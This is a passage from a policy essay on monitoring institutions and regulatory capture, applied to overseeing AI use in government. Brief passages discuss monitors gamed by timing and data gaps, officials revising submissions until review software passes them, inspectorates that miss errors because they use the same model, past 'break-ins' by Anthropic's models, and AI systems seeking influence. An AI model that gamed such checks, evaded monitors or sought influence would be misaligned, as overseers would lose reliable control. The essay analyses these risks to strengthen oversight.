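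Each federal inspection cost the agency about $3,400, or $4,250 per serious injury avoided on the lower estimate of injuries avoided and about $1,400 on the higher one. These figures exclude employers' spending on safety. Johnson and colleagues calculate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect. They could calculate this only because the lottery had already shown which kinds of workplace improved after an inspection, which is another reason to keep some inspections random.

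### Air pollution on unwatched days

Under the US Clean Air Act, some air monitors run only once every six days, on a public schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data and found significantly worse air on the other five days. The gap came from a short-term drop in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at risk of breaking the limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the temporary clean-up.

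The problem extends beyond the six-day schedule. In 2025 the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency examined monitor outages. Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026) reports that during outages soot rose by about 4% around monitors that normally collect data daily, and by 9% around those that collect it every third day. A shared cause might explain some of this, such as a heatwave that traps pollution and also breaks equipment. But local governments run many of the monitors and may have a reason to leave one broken. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tests for this by comparing the gaps in a monitor's record with the same local government's pollution alerts, which show when officials expected high pollution.

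A government could use the same test on AI companies and ministries. If a ministry's logs of human review tend to be missing in the weeks when its backlog is longest, someone may be turning off the logging when review becomes a formality. Zou's result also shows that AI indicators could be gamed even if every reading were accurate. For example, an annual reversal drill on a known date would measure only how well an office performs when it has time to prepare. Zou could detect the cheating only because satellites also passed over on unmonitored days, so a government needs at least one source of data that the monitored party does not control.

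### Why drug regulators stopped relying on reports

Drug safety is the clearest case of a regulator adding proactive monitoring to an existing complaint system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long collected voluntary reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. These reports are good for detecting rare and striking reactions, such as sudden liver failure in a young adult, but much worse for detecting an increase in a common condition. Most side effects are never reported to the regulator. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that the typical estimate of under-reporting was 94%.

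The painkiller Vioxx shows how waiting for complaints can miss a harm. It went on sale in 1999 and raised the risk of heart attacks. Many users were older patients with arthritis, some of whom would have had heart attacks anyway, so a doctor treating a heart attack had little reason to suspect the drug. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a clinical trial revealed the danger. By then, about 20 million Americans had taken it.

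In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that would look for such risks in health records. The system, Sentinel, began as a pilot in 2009 and started full operation in 2016. Insurers and health systems keep their own data, and the FDA sends each the same question, such as how many new users of a drug had a stroke within a year. They mostly send back totals. The FDA can then compare the rate among those users with the rate among people who took a different drug. Voluntary reports do not allow this comparison, because nobody knows how many patients took the drug without trouble.

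Sentinel can also show that an alarm is misleading. After the blood thinner Pradaxa went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Sentinel's pilot system showed that new users of Pradaxa were bleeding less often than new users of warfarin, an older drug. Doctors were apparently reporting bleeds with Pradaxa but not with warfarin, because warfarin's risks were already well known. A more careful FDA study of Medicare patients in 2014 confirmed that Pradaxa caused less bleeding in the brain but found more bleeding in the stomach and gut, so the pilot's result was more accurate than the reports but still partly wrong.

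Governments could combine the two methods for AI in a similar way. If a few people complained that nobody at a benefits office can overrule its software, the government could send the same query to every office to find out whether the problem was common. However, Sentinel works because hospitals and insurers already record strokes in standard codes for billing. Benefits offices do not record failed attempts to overrule software, so governments would first have to require them to do so.

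### The cost of a reporting duty

The best official estimate for a comparable duty comes from cybersecurity. A 2022 US law requires companies in critical sectors, such as energy and health care, to report major cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. In its 2024 proposed rule, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency expected the duty to cover about 316,000 organisations and produce about 210,000 reports over 11 years. It estimated the total cost at $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion.

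The cost to industry averages about $400 per organisation per year. The average is low because only about one organisation in 15 would file a report in a given year, and much of the money would go on reading the rule and preserving records. The government's share is about $109 million a year, which is nearly half of the total cost and roughly eleven times the American AI center's budget. A legislature that imposes a reporting duty would also need to pay for people to read the reports.

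SB 53 should cost industry far less in total, because it applies to only a handful of developers. A duty on the organisations that use AI would be closer in scale to the cyber rule. Suppose 10,000 large employers and public bodies each spent 40 hours a year, at $100 an hour, answering questions about which decisions they had handed over to AI and whether they could still do the work themselves. Together, they would spend $40 million a year.

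Estimates for broader AI laws are higher. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the AI Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. An organisation using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. California's privacy agency first estimated that its draft rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year. After it narrowed the rules, the estimate fell to about $1.2 billion. All these figures are forecasts made before the rules took effect, so they are rough guides at best.

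### Too many reports

Reports also take up officials' time, and a government can receive more than it can read as they arrive. US banks must tell the Treasury about transactions they suspect of involving crime, and financial firms filed about 4.6 million such reports in fiscal year 2023. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group that wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 banks in 2018 and found that law enforcement followed up on about 4% of their reports. That figure understates the reports' value, because investigators can search old ones years later when they have a suspect.

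The economist Előd Takáts has explained why banks report so much. A bank may pay a large fine for failing to report a criminal but pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer. If the fine is high enough, the safest policy is to report almost everything, and the government can then no longer tell from the reports whom the bank really suspects. Raising the fine past a certain point therefore leaves the government with less information.

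Suppose AI companies send a regulator 1,000 reports a year, 100 of them about serious problems, and its staff have time to read them all. The legislature then raises the fine for failing to report, and the companies send 20,000, of which 120 are about serious problems. If the staff can still read only 1,000 and choose them at random, they will find about six of the serious ones. Software could sort the reports, but this carries the same risk as using AI to sort complaints.

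This is a serious objection to a vague duty to report near misses. It applies less to regular usage figures, because a statistician can add up 10,000 answers to the same question without reading each one. For incidents, LawAI's list of observable events would help, since companies that know exactly what counts have less reason to report everything else. A small fee or a follow-up call for each report would also discourage careless reports, but might discourage some useful ones.

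### Small firms and late products

Many compliance costs are the same for a firm of any size. A study for the European Commission estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A set-up cost of €300,000 is 0.03% of annual revenue for a company that takes in €1 billion and 10% for one that takes in €3 million. Rules meant to restrain large AI companies could therefore protect them from small competitors.

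California limits this burden by placing SB 53's heaviest duties on large developers. Targeting by size works less well for rules about how organisations use AI, since a small company may run the software that decides benefit claims for a whole region. Sampling works better there. If a statistical office surveyed 5,000 of 300,000 organisations each year, more than 98% would have nothing to fill in.

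Delay depends mostly on when the check takes place. Suppose an AI system would let a benefits agency pay 50,000 new claimants a year two weeks sooner. A six-month review before launch would make 25,000 people wait two weeks longer. Monitoring after launch, as Sentinel does, avoids this delay, but an office may already depend on the system by the time the first bad results arrive. A review before launch is therefore easiest to justify where the old way of working would be hard to restore, and it could be short for a tool that the office can easily switch off.

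### Watching how people use AI

The most informative data on delegation to AI are records of people's conversations with chatbots. People discuss their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles in these conversations, so monitoring the records intrudes on privacy in a way that inspecting a road does not.

Aggregate analysis reduces the intrusion on privacy. In Clio, a method Anthropic described in 2024, AI models summarise individual conversations without identifying details and group the summaries by topic. The system discards any group with too few users, and analysts see only descriptions and totals for the rest. A government could receive the same kind of totals without any official reading a conversation.

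Totals still reveal information about individuals when groups are small or when someone can compare one total with another. If a department reports that 12 of its 40 staff used AI to draft disciplinary letters, and the next month reports 11 of 39, anyone who knows who left can work out that this person was one of the 12. Statisticians prevent this by adding a small random error to each figure. An error of about ten doesn't matter in a count of 50,000 but makes a count of 12 useless, so the method protects people best in large groups.

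Even if the totals identify nobody, two weaknesses remain. First, the company still holds the original conversations, which a court could demand or a hacker could steal, and a duty to report on past usage gives it a reason to keep them longer. Second, outsiders cannot check the totals without access to conversations. If a company reports that users handed over a whole task in 45% of conversations, an auditor would have to read some of them to know whether the AI classified them correctly. A government could let a few auditors read a random sample on the company's premises, which would reduce everyone's privacy a little, or ask volunteers to donate their conversations, which would produce an unrepresentative sample.

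Monitoring may also change what people do. Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly in June 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance, although reading them was legal. People who believed the state was watching their chatbot use might stop asking about their rights or how to challenge an official. A state with a detailed picture of what its citizens ask AI would also gain power over them, although the monitoring is meant to keep them from losing power.

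Governments can avoid much of this by monitoring institutions instead of individuals. An inspector can test whether a benefits office is able to overrule its software by examining the office's decisions and some of its claimants' files, without knowing what the staff ask a chatbot at home. Public auditors already handle these records under confidentiality rules.

### What carries over to loss of control

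Gradual loss of control has no agreed unit of harm and no line that marks a violation, whereas Olken's engineers could weigh the gravel and a wage inspector can compare a payslip with the legal minimum. The effect sizes and cost-benefit results in these studies therefore do not transfer. California's injury results do not show that inspections would slow the loss of human influence by 9%, or by any other figure. Nor can anyone put a price on a caseworker's influence over a decision, as Olken did when he estimated that each dollar of stolen materials cost a village $3.41 in lost use of its road.

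The finding that inspections did not reduce employment depends on the quality of the rules. Levine argued that if California's safety rules had been expensive and useless, enforcing them would have hurt firms without preventing injuries. Inspectors who enforced a bad proxy for human influence, such as a quota of human signatures, might likewise hurt firms without protecting that influence.

The evidence about how people behave when someone is or is not watching applies best to AI, because it does not depend on the kind of harm. Underpaid workers rarely go to the government even though they can check their own pay, so a lack of complaints about lost influence would be poor evidence that nobody has lost any. People who know the inspection schedule behave better on inspection days, whatever the inspector measures. A count of reports means little without the number of cases it came from, for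 AI systems as much as for drugs. The finding that audits discourage citizens from speaking up may also apply more widely, but it rests on one reanalysis of one experiment.

More of the evidence applies where a legislature can write a testable rule. The staffing rule suggested earlier for benefits offices would give inspectors a standard to enforce and researchers something to measure. A government with 400 such offices could choose 200 by lottery for unannounced inspections, give staff in the other 200 a protected way to report problems, and test all 400 two years later. The trial would show which method kept more offices able to do their own work, and what each method cost.

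## Whether the monitors would stay independent

A trial like that would work only if the inspectors reported what they found. The companies and ministries they visit can affect their budgets, bosses and career plans. A monitor is captured when it comes to serve those it monitors instead of the public. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) says that people often allege capture but seldom prove it. Usually the only evidence is that an industry had a motive or benefited from a rule.

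### Telling capture from ordinary influence

Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test. Someone who alleges capture should:

1. say what policy would serve the public, in terms that others could show to be wrong;
2. show that the actual policy moved away from this and towards the industry's interests;
3. show that the industry acted deliberately to bring about the move, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

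Suppose an AI company persuades an inspectorate to give a week's notice of each visit. This may be sensible if it gives the company time to have the right staff and records ready. But the case meets all three conditions if inspectors then find half as many faults and the company's emails show that it wanted time to hide them.

The test rules out the common shortcut of inferring capture from who benefits, since almost every policy benefits somebody. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors, and he thought researchers should work out a policy's real purpose from who gains by it. In 1927, US radio regulators refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, which spared existing stations new competition, and scholars long treated this as a classic case of capture. Moss and Carpenter,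 in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision, and that there is no evidence the stations applied improper pressure.

The standard may be too strict. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls it exceptionally demanding and notes that Carpenter and Moss themselves doubt whether any case meets it without controversy. The first condition would be especially hard to meet for a monitor of human influence, because people disagree about how much influence humans should have over an institution such as a benefits office. A captured monitor could always claim an honest difference of opinion. A testable rule, such as a minimum number of staff who can decide claims without AI, would make capture easier to prove.

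Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the monitor than without it, and strong if not. Suppose a monitor costs $10 million a year and does $50 million worth of good. Capture is weak if industry pressure destroys $15 million of that benefit, and strong if it destroys $45 million, because the remaining benefit is less than the monitor costs. They suspect that strong capture is rare, so a government that finds some capture should usually repair the monitor, not abolish it. They think the most common kind today is "corrosive" capture, in which an industry gets rules loosened or left unenforced. Stigler had worried more about established firms using strict rules against newcomers, and AI companies are accused of both.

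### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how money affects a monitor's honesty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and send their measurements to the state regulator. The safeguards were that auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could work for the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

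The safeguards did not work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one would have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. At the others:

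- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees;
- independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning;
- in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at plants that had neither chosen nor paid them, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. The plants then polluted less. The dirtiest plants improved most because they had the most to fear from an accurate report, as the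 regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, and Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have brought auditors business. An auditor could have taken both the higher fee and a bribe if nobody had repeated the readings.

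The method is harder to apply to AI because the re-checks needed something that two people could measure separately. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and take another sample, but two auditors who interview the same planners about whether they still make their own decisions may disagree even if both are honest. Tests with planted errors are easier to repeat, which gives a government worried about capture another reason to prefer them to interviews.

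### How AI companies influence their overseers

Companies can influence monitors without paying them, because monitors may share the industry's outlook, depend on companies for information, or expect to work for them later.

In 2024 Kevin Wei and three co-authors published interviews with 17 experts on US AI policy. Fifteen said AI companies influenced policy by setting its agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academics, and 9 mentioned control of information. The experts mainly feared this would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. These are informed opinions and would not pass Carpenter and Moss's test, but they suggest that people close to the process worry more about corrosive capture than about companies seeking strict rules to hurt their rivals.

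A 2026 proposal from OpenAI shows how a company can shape a policy agenda. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal described pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, far more fully than it described how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would make the assessments. If Congress enacted pre-emption first, companies would escape state rules before the federal monitor could do its work. Federal regulators set a precedent in banking when they stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks in the years before the 2008 financial crisis.

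Relying on an industry for information can bias even a well-intentioned monitor. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that policymakers who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and in AI those people mostly work for the companies that the rules would cover. Nolan McCarty, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, makes the same point about finance but does not conclude that the public always loses. A rule that relies on an industry's information may still be better than a ban or no rule. Reiss (2014) goes further, arguing that the word "capture" stigmatises close relations with industry and hides their benefits. An evaluator of AI models, for example, needs the company's engineers to explain how a system works. The danger is greater when the company also decides what the evaluator may publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence.

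People move between policy bodies and AI companies quite often. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute some years after leaving OpenAI. *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' advice to California on carrying out SB 53, discloses several more moves. By the time it came out in November 2026, one co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, worked at Anthropic, and one of the advisers, Dean Ball, worked at OpenAI. Another co-author had joined the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports. Cuéllar had earlier written the chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book on why some health agencies resist industry pressure. He attributed their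 resistance partly to having their own scientific expertise.

None of these moves is evidence of misconduct, and research in other fields is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and co-authors found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had, on the whole, been tougher in court, perhaps to show their skill. An inspector who hopes for a job at an AI company could try to impress it with either leniency or skill. Publishing each inspector's results would probably encourage inspectors to rely on skill, because leniency would be harder to hide.

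A shared outlook is the hardest influence to detect. James Kwak, another contributor to the book, describes "cultural capture", in which regulators sincerely come to believe that what is good for the industry is also good for the public. Many government testers of AI trained or worked alongside the researchers whose models they test. They tend to agree that the main danger is what models can do, which may be one reason the institutes pay so little attention to the offices that use the models. Another may be the urgency of weapons and cyberattacks. Carpenter and Moss would not call a shared belief capture unless companies had deliberately cultivated it for their own benefit. The influence also has limits. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that politicians were losing patience with AI leaders and had begun to see them as a serious political liability.

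### David Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

The best-known accusation of capture in AI policy concerns a plan for more monitoring. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November 2026 proposals "regulatory capture". Sacks argued that large laboratories could absorb the plan's fixed costs, especially if they sold a single family of models, but that the many businesses making small custom models could not.

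Part of the dispute is about where the rules would start to apply. In October Sacks criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft covered models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* estimates that the leading models now use about 10^27, so the threshold would be about a hundredth of that level and a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. A start-up that used 10^24 operations today and quadrupled its training runs each year would cross the threshold in less than two years. Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Congress could meet much of his objection by raising the threshold or adding a revenue test.

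Anthropic's defenders have two good replies, the first of which concerns motive. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies to protect, and that experts without ties to the companies share their concern. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

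The second reply is that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading developers and spare those catching up, and that limiting the pace of the best models would hurt its own business. This reply comes from a statement from Anthropic's side that the newsletter The Code reposted. It is a strong point, because a company trying to shut out rivals would hardly ask the government to hold it back while they caught up. But the statement exaggerates in claiming that SB 53 completely exempts smaller companies, since any company that trains a model above the computing threshold has to report incidents.

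Sacks has not shown capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Congress has passed nothing, so no policy has changed, and he would also need evidence that Anthropic chose a low threshold to burden its competitors. But sincere people can propose rules that serve their own interests without realizing it. Noah (2026), writing from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Congress could accept Amodei's case for embedded evaluators and still leave the thresholds, the tests and the choice of evaluators to people with no stake in any AI company.

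### When a new government changes the monitor

Politicians can redirect a monitor more easily than companies can. In 1995 a new majority in the US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised legislators on technology for more than 20 years. In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the US AI Safety Institute's name and made it the industry's main point of contact in the government.

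The offices that could monitor AI more cheaply than a new inspectorate are also vulnerable to political dismissals. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, and a federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate those who sued. That August he dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. She had been appointed to a fixed four-year term, so such terms offer limited protection.

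Voters may want such changes, and a new government may honestly conclude that a monitor wastes money. Carpenter and Moss think loosening a rule through elected politicians is less likely to count as capture than loosening it inside an agency. In the same book, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees at the US mine safety agency affected how it enforced the rules, beyond any influence from mining companies.

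An inspectorate that monitored human influence would be unusually vulnerable because it would inspect the government's own departments. A minister whose department fails a drill in working without its AI system has an immediate reason to cut the inspectorate's budget, and may sit in the cabinet that sets it. The inspectorate would be safer if it belonged to the legislature. The head of the US Government Accountability Office, for example, serves for 15 years and the president cannot dismiss them. Belonging to the legislature helps less when the same party controls both the legislature and the executive.

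### Monitors that depend on AI

A government inspectorate would soon need AI. No team of people could read the hundreds of millions of transcripts that Anthropic searched for past break-ins by its models. But an inspectorate that uses AI to read reports and draft findings may lose influence in the same way as the offices it monitors.

Suppose an inspectorate receives 20,000 reports a year. Software chooses 200 for people to examine and drafts a finding on each. Inspectors edit the drafts, and the chief inspector signs them. People hold every position in the inspectorate, as they do on the all-human committee with an AI secretary, but the software controls what they see. After a few years, most of the staff have never read a report that the software did not select, so they cannot judge the selection.

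The inspectorate's independence could decline for a long time without a complaint. Ministries would be content with mild findings, the annual report would come out on time, and the public would see a busy inspectorate. The inspectorate would watch for this kind of decline in the rest of government, but nobody would have the job of watching for it in the inspectorate itself.

An inspectorate's AI software would probably come from a company it oversees. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies an AI assistant for $1. A supplier could benefit from such a deal without interfering in the inspectorate's work, because officials would hesitate to recommend withdrawing a model they relied on to do their jobs. Dependence alone is enough to cause this problem, though the risk would be greater if some AI systems came to seek influence, as Christiano feared.

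A monitor may also miss the same mistakes as the office it is checking. Suppose a benefits office's AI system wrongly refuses 100 claims, and an inspectorate using a different model finds 70 of the mistakes. If the inspectorate used the office's model instead, it might find only 20, because whatever caused the mistakes the first time would probably cause them again. The inspectorate would then report that the office was doing well.

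Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, adds a danger that appears after an election. In his mathematical model, government actions are clearly permitted, clearly forbidden or contested. A review system passes some and flags others, and it must do so consistently to be fair and defensible. If a later government with worse intentions inherits the system, it can use that consistency to learn where the boundary lies. To turn an agency against its opponents, its staff can then revise a submission until the software passes it, instead of having to persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively.

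If each version of a dubious submission has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is 27% after three attempts and 88% after 20. Peterson finds that once blatant abuses have become too risky, making the criteria clearer and more uniform can help people who want to exploit them. Later governments may also find the system hard to remove. His paper is theoretical and does not measure any real government, and he does not reject consistent rules or records, which courts and auditors need. But his findings suggest that an inspectorate should limit and record attempts to clear its software, and keep some human review that officials cannot predict.

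Human staff also act as a check by disagreeing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* notes that soldiers and civil servants have varied values that often differ from the president's, and this restrains what a president can do. An inspectorate with 100 inspectors has 100 people who might object to a dishonest report or tell a journalist about it. If software lets ten people do the same work and the rest are let go, the inspectorate loses 90 possible whistleblowers.

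An inspectorate can test itself without using much staff time. Each year its staff could read 400 of the 20,000 reports, chosen at random, before seeing which ones the software flagged. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 133 hours, less than a month of one person's time. If the readers find 20 serious problems and the software flagged only eight of them, it is missing about 60%, although with only 20 cases the true figure could be much higher or lower. An outside body should choose the sample and compare the results, since an inspectorate has little reason to publicize its own decline.

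### Several monitors, and complaints about them

It is harder for a company to get a favourable finding if several separately funded monitors have to agree. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort have shown that dividing information among regulators can make collusion more expensive. But McCarty's work suggests that if skill is scarce, dividing it leaves each monitor weaker and more dependent on the industry. If three bodies shared the 33 specialists the American center could afford, each would have 11 and might leave the difficult work to the other two. It would probably be better to have one main monitor and a much smaller, separately funded one that repeats a random selection of the main monitor's inspections, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

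Random assignment costs little and stops a company from choosing a lenient auditor. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. If there are only two, a company will be assigned each one every other year on average and can build friendly relationships with both. Random assignment would work better for checks on offices that use AI, because many more people could learn to do them. Random assignment also has to be compulsory. A company that invites evaluators can choose them, and under California's scheme of licensed verifiers it can decline an audit altogether.

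Published data let outsiders check a monitor's conclusions. Moss and Carpenter cite evidence that press coverage can defeat a powerful industry. In 1980, for example, after national coverage of contamination at Love Canal in New York State, Congress passed a toxic waste cleanup law over the chemical industry's objections. A gradual loss of control is unlikely to produce such a story, so publication would help mainly if researchers and journalists regularly read the figures. They would need results for each office and a record of every change in method, because a monitor can use a national average or a new definition to hide a decline.

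None of these measures would reveal that a manager had deleted a finding before publication. Someone who knew would have to report it, so proactive monitoring also needs a channel for complaints. The likely complainants are inspectors whose conclusions were removed, caseworkers who told an inspector about a problem and could not find it in the report, and evaluators who lost work after a critical finding. Their complaints would be easier to act on than a citizen's complaint about losing influence over society, because a deleted finding has a date, a document and at least one witness who understands it. In Robodebt, an official who knew about the 2014 legal advice could have used such a channel to challenge the Ombudsman's report.

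The complaints should go to someone other than the monitor, such as a legislative committee or a court. Elizabeth Magill's chapter in the Carpenter and Moss volume recommends wider court review, partly because judges with lifetime appointments are harder to capture. But a court can act only if someone with the right to sue brings a case, and a monitor that has become too lenient may not have injured anyone in a way the law recognises. A legislature could solve this by giving unions, professional bodies and civil liberties groups the right to sue. Companies would use the same channels to complain about inspectors who were too strict, so whoever received the complaints would need to know what each complainant stood to gain.

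### Capture when a government waits for complaints

A government that relies on complaints has no inspectors for an industry to capture, but it still needs officials to decide which complaints to pursue, and well-organised groups complain most. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) studied almost 1,700 public comments on proposed US federal rules. Only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and they had more influence where businesses supplied a larger share of the comments.

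Other groups could also bias the monitoring. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that capture can happen without corruption, and that AI threatens many established interests, including schools, lawyers, health care and the media. These groups would probably send a large share of any complaints about lost human control. An overseer who simply followed the complaints might protect lawyers' fees, for example by requiring a lawyer to sign documents that clients could manage with AI. A patrol could make the same mistake if professional bodies wrote its tests. However, the political scientist Gunnar Trumbull has found that consumers and other large, scattered groups organise more effectively than Olson's theory predicts, partly because the public sees their claims as legitimate.

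Sacks prefers a tool based on complaints. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants product liability, under which injured people sue, to discipline AI companies in place of a government approval system. The EU's strict liability rules take effect on December 9, 2026. Lawsuits have an advantage here because a company would struggle to capture every judge who might hear a case. But the company can still settle before a court decides anything, or lobby the legislature to change the law. Liability also requires an injury that a court would recognise, which a gradual loss of control may not cause.

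Capture may be easier to notice in an inspectorate than in a complaints office. If an inspectorate has to publish 110 inspections a year and publishes only 60, anyone can see the shortfall. A complaints office has no such target, so a fall in the number of complaints it handles may not look like a failure.
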